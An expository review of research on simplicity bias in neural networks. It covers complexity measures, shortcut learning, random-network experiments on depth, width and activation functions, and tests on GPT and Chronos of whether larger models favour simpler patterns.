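# Whether simplicity bias strengthens or weakens as neural networks grow and are pretrained

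## What simplicity bias is and three ways to measure it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with the names of the animals in them. Modern networks have so many parameters that many different functions would match the examples, including absurd ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, recalls that standard training methods reach over 90% accuracy on the training photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, even when every photograph is labeled at random. Such a network could also memorize the label of each real photograph, but in practice training mostly produces a more orderly function. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network or training procedure to arrive at simple functions when more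 complex ones would fit the training data equally well.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates simplicity bias with curve fitting. When a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power, is fitted to points on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients pass through every point. Suppose the fitting error also includes a penalty γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient, with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. The perfect fit with the smallest penalty is then the straight line, with every coefficient from w₂ upward at zero. The polynomial can still fit a complicated curve by using the higher powers, and one of order 150 with a penalty of this kind can even fit pure noise. Simplicity bias in this sense is a preference among possible fits that doesn't rule any out. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*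 (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) notes that deep networks favour simple solutions even without an explicit penalty.

Several researchers have attributed networks' good performance on data outside the training set to this tendency. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) described a drawback in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their example is a classifier that separates white swans from bears. A very simple rule based on colour is right almost every time, but it fails on polar bears. A rule based on body shape would handle those too, but it is more complicated.

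### What counts as simple

Carlsmith complains in *Scheming AIs* that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion they mean. Shah and colleagues use a geometric notion, counting the straight pieces that the boundary between two classes needs for a classifier to do as well as possible with a given feature. A colour threshold needs one piece, and a feature whose classes alternate in bands needs several.

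A more general notion is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces a given object. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a high one, because no program can do much better than to contain the whole list. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of n-bit strings have a complexity of n − k or less. For example, at most one string in 1,024 has a program at least 11 bits shorter than itself. No general method computes the exact value, so researchers use upper bounds, such as the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it.

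Description length applies the same idea to learning from data. It is the number of bits needed to state a model, plus the bits needed to state the data given that model. Suppose someone wants to send the labels for 2,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, to a person who already has the pictures. Without a rule, this takes 2,000 bits, one per label. Now suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the photographs, with grass for cows and sand for camels. If the sender and receiver share this rule, a good code needs about 0.29 bits per label, or about 570 bits for all the labels, plus the bits needed to state the rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats simplicity bias as a tendency to minimise this total description length.

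### Shortcuts, core features and worst groups

The cows and camels come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), where a network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows a real failure of this kind, in which recognition software finds cows in alpine pastures but misses or misclassifies them on a beach.

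Grass is a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The animal's outline is the core feature, which determines the label and still predicts it when conditions change. Many papers use the term "spurious feature" for a shortcut. *DDB* (2025), a paper on such misleading correlations, gives the example of identifying people with blond hair in a collection of portraits. Hair colour is the core feature, while gender and hair length happen to correlate with it.

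A shortcut and the intended rule often fit the training data equally well. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a small network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the task, and the network learns to use position. It scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than guessing when the shapes move. This failure shows up in its out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data drawn from conditions that differ from the training data. Models with high ordinary accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, so researchers also measure effective robustness, the out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict.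 If models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically get 60% under changed conditions, a model that gets 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of ten percentage points.

Another common measure is worst-group accuracy, which *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines as the lowest accuracy in any group of the test data. The groups are formed by label and shortcut: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand, and camels on grass. A classifier that relies on grass can be right on 95% of all photographs and wrong on every cow on sand. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), models that rely on core features have more even accuracy across the groups.

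### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the long tail

Most people with only 2,000 photographs now start from a network that has already gone through pretraining, a broad first training on large data, rather than train one from scratch. They then continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on one task. CLIP, for example, is an image model pretrained on pictures together with text, and researchers often fine-tune it to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. Language models can also go through post-training, further training that turns them into assistants. A network pretrained on millions of web photographs may have processed many cows on beaches before it is fine-tuned on a set with 95% tidy backgrounds.

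Large datasets also contain a long tail, the many kinds of example that each occur rarely in the training data. Feldman gives the example of the label "bird", which covers many species in many poses and kinds of light, most of them uncommon. Some kinds appear only once. He measures memorization of a label as the probability that a model labels the example correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. If the difference is large, say above 0.5, the model has memorized the label, since it would not have learned it from the rest of the data.

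Feldman argues that such memorization can be necessary for good accuracy on new data. An odd photograph may belong to a kind that makes up one in every few thousand pictures, in which case fitting it helps with later pictures of that kind, or it may be an outlier that never recurs. A learner cannot tell which from one photograph, so if it skips all odd photographs, it also loses the useful ones. In an example with 50,000 kinds, frequencies that fall off as 1/rank, and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only sample of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. The result comes from an idealised model in which the learner often cannot infer the label of one kind from the others.

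Memorization also has other meanings. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) distinguishes label memorization, counterfactual memorization and exact memorization of text. Work on language models mostly concerns extractable memorization, a form of exact memorization in which a model completes a training text word for word when given its beginning.

### Three questions about one set of photographs

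Discussions of whether simplicity bias changes with size often conflate three questions: how strongly a model prefers a simple hypothesis among those that fit, which of several predictive features it uses, and how much of the long tail it learns or memorizes. The cows and camels example shows how the answers can differ.

Suppose the background rule is right for 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs. The outline rule is right for 90 of the other 100, because the animal's outline is clear in them. The remaining ten fit neither rule. One might show a cow on a beach, half hidden behind a dune so that its back looks like a hump. The table describes four classifiers that training might produce. Its last column gives accuracy on new photographs with the same mix, assuming that storing one photograph doesn't help classify any other.

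| Classifier | Training accuracy | Photographs memorized | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule only | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Background rule plus stored exceptions | 100% | 100 | 0% |
| Outline rule only | 99.5% | 0 | 90% |
| Outline rule plus stored exceptions | 100% | 10 | 90% |

The preference for simple hypotheses is how much more probability a model gives to a low-complexity pattern than to an equally available complex one. To measure it here, an experimenter would remove the 100 exceptions, so that background and outline fit the remaining 1,900 photographs equally well, and then train several networks. If the networks consistently learn the background rule, the simpler of the two, the preference is strong. Goldblum and colleagues do something similar with language models, comparing the probabilities a model gives to number sequences of different complexity.

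Shortcut reliance is how much a model's predictions depend on a shortcut rather than on the core feature. Shah and colleagues measure it by shuffling one feature across the examples, so that it no longer predicts the label. A classifier whose accuracy falls to 50% when backgrounds are shuffled relied only on the background, while one whose accuracy stays the same did not use it. Worst-group accuracy is less direct evidence of reliance, because a group can be hard to classify for other reasons. For example, the outline classifiers in the table misclassify one in ten cows on sand, even though they don't use the background.

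Without the exceptions, the two measurements coincide, which is probably one reason people treat them as one. With the exceptions included, the background rule fits less well than the outline rule. To match every label, it needs a list of 100 exceptions, while the outline rule needs ten. Which rule is shorter when combined with its exceptions depends on whether the outline rule takes more bits to state than the 90 extra exceptions do, so a strong preference for short descriptions could lead to either classifier. Marty and colleagues argue along these lines that a learner with an unchanged preference moves from the shortcut to the core feature when it has enough data.

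Knowing which feature a model uses also isn't enough to tell what it has memorized. Both classifiers with stored exceptions have perfect training accuracy, yet one of them fails on every new cow on sand. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports a similar gap in networks with more parameters than they need. These networks perform much worse on the worst group in testing than in training, unless training includes strong enough regularization, that is, pressure toward simpler solutions. A strong simplicity bias is also compatible with a good deal of memorization, as the polynomial that passes through noise shows.

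### What grows when a model grows

"Larger" usually refers to the number of parameters, but a large model has commonly also been trained on more examples, on more varied examples, and for more steps. Each of these has a different effect in the cow and camel example. More parameters let the network represent a complicated rule about the animal's outline or a longer list of exceptions. With ten times as many photographs from the same farms and deserts, the background still predicts the animal 95% of the time, but the number of exceptions rises from 100 to 1,000. Adding photographs from beaches, barns and zoos lowers that percentage. More steps give the network time to fit whatever it did not fit early in training. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large and varied datasets contained many shortcuts, so adding data does not guarantee that any particular shortcut disappears.

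Model size, training time and the amount of data also interact. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes networks whose test error falls, rises and then falls again as parameters increase, with a similar pattern over the course of training. Near the peak, where the network is just large enough to fit its training set, more data can even increase the test error. Evhub's 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around* argues from such curves that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. A commenter, samsamoa, replied that the effect appears only when networks are trained far past the point where practitioners normally stop. If so, the result of comparing models of different sizes can depend on how many steps they were trained for.

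Published comparisons of small and large models rarely hold all of this fixed. Huh and colleagues compare 78 image models that differ in architecture, training objective and dataset. Goldblum and colleagues write of "bigger and better" versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so the versions differ in quality as well as size. Controlled experiments exist, but mostly on small networks and artificial tasks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) calls the role of simplicity bias at larger scale underexplored, and adds that trained image models are hard to tell apart by their simplicity bias because large-scale training makes them so similar.

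Huh and colleagues hypothesize that the bigger a deep network is, the more strongly it favors simple fits. Wilson similarly argues that larger models often have stronger biases, and disputes the common assumption that more flexible models have weaker ones. Under that assumption, a larger network should rely less on simple rules and learn more of the complicated and rare patterns.

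## Random networks: how depth, width and weight size change the preference for simple functions

Some researchers study networks before any training to separate the effect of a network's size from the effects of its data and training time. A network with random weights already computes some function, though usually a useless one. If such networks compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, at least part of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture. Researchers can then enlarge the network in one way at a time and see what changes.

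The networks in these experiments consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The ReLU, a very common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Another, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that maps every number to between −1 and 1. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units per layer. Increasing either adds parameters.

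### Counting functions of seven bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network small enough for them to count the functions it computes. The parameter-function map gives the function that a network computes for each setting of its parameters. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so listing the output for each combination in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string that describes the function completely. A network that always outputs 0 gives 128 zeros, and one that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such strings, and the network could produce almost all of them.

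In one experiment, researchers drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(128 ln 2 × r), so the most common one made up roughly 1% of the draws. If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never repeat one. If the formula holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, of which the sample could show only about eight.

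To measure complexity, they used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which reads a string from left to right and counts the distinct patterns it has to store. All the frequent functions had low complexity. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a random network computes the function f, K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) about a thousandfold. The bound gives the form of any preference for simple functions but does not prove that a particular map has one, which is why the counting was necessary.

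Simple functions are common because many parameter settings produce them. For example, a large negative constant in the output unit makes the output 0 for every input, almost regardless of the other weights. A function without any pattern needs a much more precise combination of weights.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also predicted from theory that once a network is large enough to compute all the functions, adding more parameters should barely change the preference. Beyond that size, the bound depends on the number of parameters only through a and b. They did check that the preference itself exists in a larger network, a four-layer image network that labeled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The more probable labelings were again the less complex ones.

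### Ordered and chaotic networks

The experiment left open whether the preference makes trained networks accurate on new data. ReLU networks showed it to about the same degree whatever distribution the weights came from, so nobody could weaken it to test this. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken it in tanh networks. They drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero and raised its standard deviation, σw, from 1 to 8. When the weights are small, a tanh network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. Larger weights push it into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow.

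The preference for simple functions weakened as σw rose in networks with ten layers of 40 units on the same seven-bit problem. Mingard and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks from different random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with σw = 8 made far more errors than those with σw = 1. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σw = 1 networks typically learned simpler ones. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

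The gap is surprisingly large, because the σw = 8 networks still strongly preferred simple functions. Their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. At σw = 1, the probability of each function falls at about the rate 2⁻ᴷ, so the two trends cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at one level would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those at a level 100 bits lower. A slightly weaker preference for simple functions can therefore produce networks that almost always compute complex ones.

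The same counting explains why a greater capacity for complex functions does not have to hurt performance. Mingard and colleagues discarded any solution above a set complexity limit. As they raised the limit past the complexity of the target, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data got steadily worse. The σw = 1 networks hardly changed, because they rarely reached the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

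They also predicted the outcome of training from the random networks. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies how common something was beforehand by how well it fits the evidence:

P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ

P(K) is the share of random networks with complexity K, ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity, and m is the number of training examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance (0.9⁶⁴) of matching 64 examples. The formula reproduced the main trends in the trained networks' complexity for both values of σw, three target functions and several training set sizes.

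In tanh networks with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, error on new images rose with both weight size (σw) and the number of layers. Width did not have the same effect, and calculations for infinitely wide networks closely matched the results of the small ones. Mingard and colleagues conclude that size "is not an important factor" in why networks generalize at all, though width can still matter for smaller improvements. They could not make the preference for simple functions much stronger.

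### Which components matter

ReLU and tanh networks respond so differently to depth that the activation function itself seems to be a source of the preference. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by feeding random networks the two coordinates of each point on a grid and shading the point according to the output. Simple functions produce smooth gradients, while complex ones look like static. They scored the functions by how much fine-grained variation they contained, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well they compressed, and the three scores agreed closely.

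Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at any depth and any weight size. Multiplying the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by ten only multiplies its output by ten, whereas the same change turns tanh into almost a step function. Complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size in networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, but only slightly with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

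Two other common components lowered complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard average and spread, removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the signal can bypass the activation function, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals by one another, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity. Language models combine all of these components. GPT-2, an early language model, produces simple sequences even before training, and changing the activation function in the untrained model shifted the complexity of its output much as it did in the small networks.

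Width had no effect on the preference for simple functions, because the contributions of a layer's units average out to something that does not depend on their number. A wider network can represent more functions after training, but a random draw of its weights is no more likely to give a complex one.

Teney and colleagues then trained networks on digits shown beside a coloured band. In the training data, both the digit and the intensity of the colour predicted the label, so colour was a shortcut. They adjusted the networks' preference for simple functions by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions, networks with small constants had low complexity before training and relied on colour after it. Intermediate constants gave the best accuracy on the digit, and larger ones reduced it. In this small setting, a weaker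 preference for simple functions reduced reliance on the shortcut, but only up to a point.

The 2025 follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by Teney, Jiang and colleagues, examines how much different tasks need the preference for simple functions. An outer training loop designed an activation function for each dataset, while an inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with it. For image classification, the search improved very little on the ReLU, and when it started from a ReLU it ended close to GELU. When the networks instead had to predict the class as a number, new activation functions gave clear improvements, and the better networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, such as credit records, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, and the learned activation functions closed the gap. A small change in a table entry, such as the day of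 the week, can abruptly change the right answer, whereas similar pictures usually have the same label.

### Depth and rank

Another line of work finds that depth strengthens the preference for simplicity, using a different definition of simple. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's internal representations vary. Deeper networks had a lower effective rank both at initialization and after training. They conjecture that a larger share of a deep network's parameter settings gives low-rank representations. Repeated multiplication may explain this. If each layer keeps one direction at full size and halves another, four layers shrink the second to a sixteenth.

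They also inserted extra linear layers, which have weights but no activation function, into existing networks. This adds parameters without expanding the set of functions the network can represent, because several linear layers in a row can do no more than one. The larger networks had lower rank and better accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet. This is the clearest case here of added parameters making a network simpler and more accurate.

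*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves that infinitely deep networks trained with a penalty on large weights tend towards low-rank functions. Its other results suggest that this also holds for large finite depths.

However, low rank does not guarantee good accuracy. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) varies the depth and width of a block of ReLU layers at the end of image classifiers. After training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, deeper blocks gave lower-rank outputs, and wider blocks generally gave higher-rank ones. Lower rank mostly went with worse accuracy on new images. The exception was neural collapse, where the examples of each class converge on a single point. Networks in that state had low rank and the best accuracy.

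These results are compatible with the finding that depth makes tanh networks more complex, because a function can have low rank and still have a lot of fine detail. An example is a function that depends only on a point's horizontal position but switches between black and white fifty times across the picture.

### When adding parameters pays: SimBa

The evidence so far concerns which functions a network favours, and most of it comes from small networks. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) connected this preference to a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In that field, making an ordinary network larger often makes it perform worse.

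"SimBa: Simplicity Bias for Scaling Up Parameters in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives each architecture a simplicity score. The score is the average of 1/c over 100 sets of random weights, where c is higher when the network's function, evaluated on a grid of 90,000 points, has more fine detail. The paper scores untrained networks because the data in reinforcement learning change throughout training, which makes trained networks hard to compare. Its own architecture, SimBa, combines standardized inputs, residual connections and layer normalization, and it scored higher than a plain network.

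On three simulated humanoid control tasks, Lee and colleagues widened the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. The plain network got worse as it grew, while SimBa kept improving. When they compared it with two other architectures designed for scaling, those with higher scores gained more from added parameters. On a harder set of tasks, residual connections alone added about 50 points to the average reward, layer normalization alone about 150, and the full combination about 550.

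The score predicts which architectures benefit from growth, but simplicity may not cause the benefit. Layer normalization also keeps signals at a consistent scale, which Lee and colleagues say makes the network's predictions less variable. That could explain much of the gain even if the function's complexity made no difference.

### From random networks to trained ones

Several comparisons suggest that the preference for simple functions survives training. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, reached individual functions about as often as random sampling from the weight settings that fit the training data would. When Teney and colleagues started training from weights that already computed a complex function, an architecture that favoured simplicity still did not produce complex solutions.

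The agreement between random and trained networks is weaker for width. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random networks that happened to fit a small training set perfectly with networks that SGD had trained to fit it. Greater width improved accuracy on new data in the trained networks but not in the random ones, so the benefit came from SGD. Greater depth reduced accuracy similarly in both kinds of network, which suggests the architecture is the cause.

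| Change | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| More width | No change in complexity | Higher rank in classifier blocks; better accuracy on small training sets |
| More depth, ReLU | Almost no change in fine detail; lower rank | Lower rank; accuracy better in some experiments and worse in others |
| More depth, tanh | More complex functions | More errors on new images |
| Larger initial weights, ReLU | Almost no change | Not compared in these experiments |
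| Larger initial weights, tanh | More complex functions | More errors on simple targets and new images |
| Residual connections and layer normalization | Simpler functions | Larger gains from added width in reinforcement learning |

Random networks give little support to the idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger networks favour simple fits more strongly, except when size is measured by depth and simplicity by low rank. Modern language models use GELU-like activation functions, layer normalization and residual connections, so making them deeper or wider should do little to change their preference for simple functions before training. If larger language models favour simple patterns more, the more likely causes are training and data. Mingard and colleagues similarly attribute much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 to biases that the training algorithm adds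 to the simplicity bias present at initialization.

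## Number sequences: larger models favour simpler patterns

Language models assign a probability to any text, including a list of numbers, so researchers can use them to test whether size affects simplicity bias after training. Goldblum and colleagues compared the probabilities that several sizes of GPT-3 gave to number sequences of known complexity. Simpler sequences got much higher probabilities, and the difference was clearest in the larger models.

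### Sequences from expression trees

The sequences came from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i, counted from 0, using addition, multiplication and integer division, which drops the remainder. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. Each formula can be drawn as an expression tree, which branches at each operation. Because there are so few ingredients, Goldblum and colleagues could list all the small trees and find the shortest code for a tree that produces a given sequence. The length of that code is the sequence's complexity. Adding a constant for the rules of the code gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. These formulas can express far less than a real programming language, but a sequence's complexity under them can be calculated exactly.

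GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Goldblum and colleagues entered each digit as a separate token, put commas between the numbers, and added up the log-probabilities of the digits. Every extra digit lowers the total, so they cut all sequences off at 30 digits to compare them fairly. The sequence for (2 + i) × i, for example, ends after 195 and the first digit of 224.

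The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. This is close to the Solomonoff prior, a rule from the 1960s that halves an object's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. A model without a simplicity bias would give simple and complex sequences the same probability. Davinci, the largest variant at 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the much smaller Ada did. Goldblum and colleagues report that the exponential fall is especially marked in the larger variants, but they only plot the curves and don't estimate the difference in slope.

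They also tracked the probabilities digit by digit. All the models became more confident as a sequence went on, and Davinci did so faster than the smaller variants.

### The same test before training

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the preference needs training data by generating a million ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s, each from a GPT-2 model with fresh random weights. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest unit that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Low-complexity strings were exponentially more common. The untrained models could also predict the next digit of a simple string. Their average accuracy over all 1,024 strings has to be exactly 50%, so they must do worse than chance on some of the others.

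Goldblum and colleagues then generated 100,000 longer sequences, of 100 digits each, from every model. Random coin flips had an average complexity of 98.36.

| Model | Average complexity, untrained | Average complexity, trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained models were only about 0.36 below coin flips. With so many samples the difference is statistically certain, but it is the same at every size, which fits the results on random networks, where width made no difference. Training lowered the average by 37 points in the smallest model and 52 in the largest. Most of that increase with size came between Base and Medium, and the step to Large added only two points. All sizes of GPT-2 had the same training data, so this comparison isolates size better than the one between GPT-3 variants.

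If the measure is the length of the repeating unit here too, as the value for coin flips suggests, a run of 99 zeros followed by a 1 would score 100, as high as a sequence with no pattern. A low average would then mainly reflect how often a model gets stuck in exact repetition. Goldblum and colleagues regard repetition as one case of a general preference for low complexity, and Teney and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of untrained models may explain why language models repeat themselves. But repetition is a much narrower kind of pattern than the formulas in the GPT-3 experiment, which include sequences that never repeat, such as the one from (2 + i) × i.

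### Preference or better recognition

Davinci's results could come from a stronger preference for simple rules or from being better at recognising them. There are 144 formulas of the same size as (2 + i) × i: three slots that can each hold 2 or i, two operations with three options each, and two possible arrangements. An ideal predictor that assigned equal probability to these formulas, and no others, would give the correct 30 digits a probability of about 1 in 144. A predictor that recognised no pattern would give every 30-digit sequence, simple or complex, a probability of 1 in 10³⁰. A model that identified the rule after ten digits and predicted the rest with certainty would give the correct sequence a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰.

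The probabilities of simple sequences therefore rise as a model gets better at working out rules, even if its preference among rules stays the same. Davinci's faster gain in confidence suggests that this explains at least part of the result. Comparing Ada with Davinci cannot separate this explanation from a stronger preference for simple rules, because Davinci is both larger and better at predicting text in general. Comparing models of different sizes that predict ordinary text equally well would separate them better.

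The training text could also explain why larger models favour simpler sequences. Number sequences on the web are mostly simple ones, such as page numbers, years and multiplication tables. A model that predicts web text well should therefore expect simple sequences, and larger models usually fit their training text better. The preference would then be real, but it would come from the data. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the stronger preference of trained GPT-2 to its training on structured text. Untrained models also have a small preference, which cannot come from data, but it does not grow with size.

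The experiment also contains no shortcuts, because the same rule fits the first terms and generated the later ones. Predicting the simple continuation is therefore never a mistake. In the photographs of cows and camels, the simplest rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, so we can't infer from Davinci's preference for simple sequences whether a larger image model would rely more on grass.

### Two continuations of one series

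Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version of the experiment in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested several sizes of Chronos, a model that forecasts series such as electricity demand. Chronos sorts numerical values into bins and treats each bin like a word, so it can give a probability to any continuation of a series, much as a language model does with text.

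Each trial starts with a straight line or a single wave as the context. The simple continuation extends the line or wave, and the complex one also adds extra waves. Each added wave takes a set number of bits to describe its frequency, height and starting point. If these take two, three and three bits, two added waves make the complex continuation 16 bits longer to describe. Yu and colleagues compute the probability that a model gives each continuation, and count a win when the simple one is more probable and half a win when the two are nearly tied. The win rate over many pairs measures how strongly a model favours the simple continuation at a given difference in complexity.

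Without further adjustment, every model would almost always choose the simple continuation, because the complex one would obviously break with the context. Yu and colleagues therefore introduce the extra waves gradually, keep their total energy the same as the number of bits rises, and let traces of them appear in the context when the difference in complexity is small or moderate. When the two continuations are equally complex, they are interchangeable and the win rate is about 50%. Yu and colleagues designed the test so that all models approach 100% when the difference is very large. Between these extremes, the largest Chronos model consistently favoured the simple continuation more often than the smaller ones did.

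This design addresses some of the objections to the GPT-3 experiment. Both continuations follow the same context and have the same length, so a larger model's general advantage in prediction mostly cancels out. The test generates its series artificially, so a model cannot have memorized them as it might have memorized the square numbers. The comparison therefore comes much closer to measuring a model's preference between two hypotheses available to it.

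However, the simple continuation extends the pattern that dominates the context, so a model that recognises patterns better will choose it more often. Yu and colleagues partly accept this reading, since they describe the models with higher curves as "better at recognizing and penalizing unnecessary structure". The preference may also come from training data, since they note that in many real time series the main structure varies slowly, while faster variation often looks like noise.

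Another part of their paper suggests that copying could also explain the larger models' higher win rates. Chronos often finds an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the latest one and copies what came after it. In one example, the swings of a wave first grew and then shrank. Chronos matched the end of the series to its beginning and predicted that the swings would grow again, when they should have kept shrinking. With a regular wave, copying produces the simple continuation without comparing complexity. If larger models copy more accurately, that alone would raise their win rates. Copying explains less about the straight lines, where no earlier stretch has the right values.

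A sharper test would use a context that fits both rules equally well. After 1, 2, 4, the next number could be 8, if each term doubles, or 7, if the steps increase by one each time. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) found that when two rules fit the same examples in a prompt, GPT-4 followed the simpler one, but a result for one model does not show how the choice changes with size.

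### The claim that bigger models have a stronger bias

The best-known statement of the claim comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues argue that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. They say that simplicity bias stops a network with a billion parameters from finding an overcomplicated representation of its own, and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". A larger network can fit the data in more ways, but a stronger preference for simple fits should leave it with fewer likely solutions.

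To support this, they cite seven works, from Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction to the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues. Most of these concern whether a preference for simplicity exists, rather than how it changes with size. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected extra parameters to matter little in large networks. The two works most relevant to size are the low-rank study discussed earlier, which varied depth, and the paper by Goldblum and colleagues, who ask readers to treat several of their experiments as proofs of concept.

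The paper's own experiments measure how similar different models' representations are, not how simple they are, so they do not settle the question. Representations do become more similar as models become more capable, but Huh and colleagues offer two explanations for this besides simplicity bias. Larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution, and training on more tasks leaves fewer solutions that work for all of them. Either could make models more alike without any change in simplicity bias.

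Wilson supports his similar claim by arguing that large networks fit their data well and can still be compressed into small files, which puts an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the functions they have learned. Yu and colleagues likewise found that some of the large weight matrices in Chronos compress well, and they conclude that the extra parameters add little expressive power. This is good evidence that large networks learn simpler functions than their parameter counts suggest. Showing that those functions are simpler than the ones small networks learn would require comparing the compressed sizes of small and large models with similar accuracy.

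These sources are not independent. Wilson co-authored both the GPT-3 and Chronos experiments, and Huh and colleagues cite the GPT-3 paper. The direct evidence that larger trained models favour simple sequences more strongly therefore comes from two experiments with overlapping teams.

### Coin flips, sentences and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the expression-tree experiment on language models from 2025 or 2026. Related tests on earlier models give mixed results.

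*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) examined the coin flips that GPT models write. Most of the models wrote sequences that were more alike than real coin flips would be, and GPT-4 repeated the same runs of ten flips more often than the others. The exception was the ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5, whose sequences differed from each other more than chance would predict. GPT-3.5 models with other kinds of post-training did not behave this way, so post-training can probably change the result without a change in model size. The test also differs from the GPT-3 one because it measures what a model writes when asked for randomness.

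A model that gives simple sequences high probability may still write needlessly long explanations when asked for explicit rules. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), language models received facts about invented creatures and had to explain some observations by proposing general rules. In one case, the rule "every gomper is rainy" explained all the observations. One model gave that rule but also added "every dropant is rainy", which was unnecessary because all dropants are gompers.

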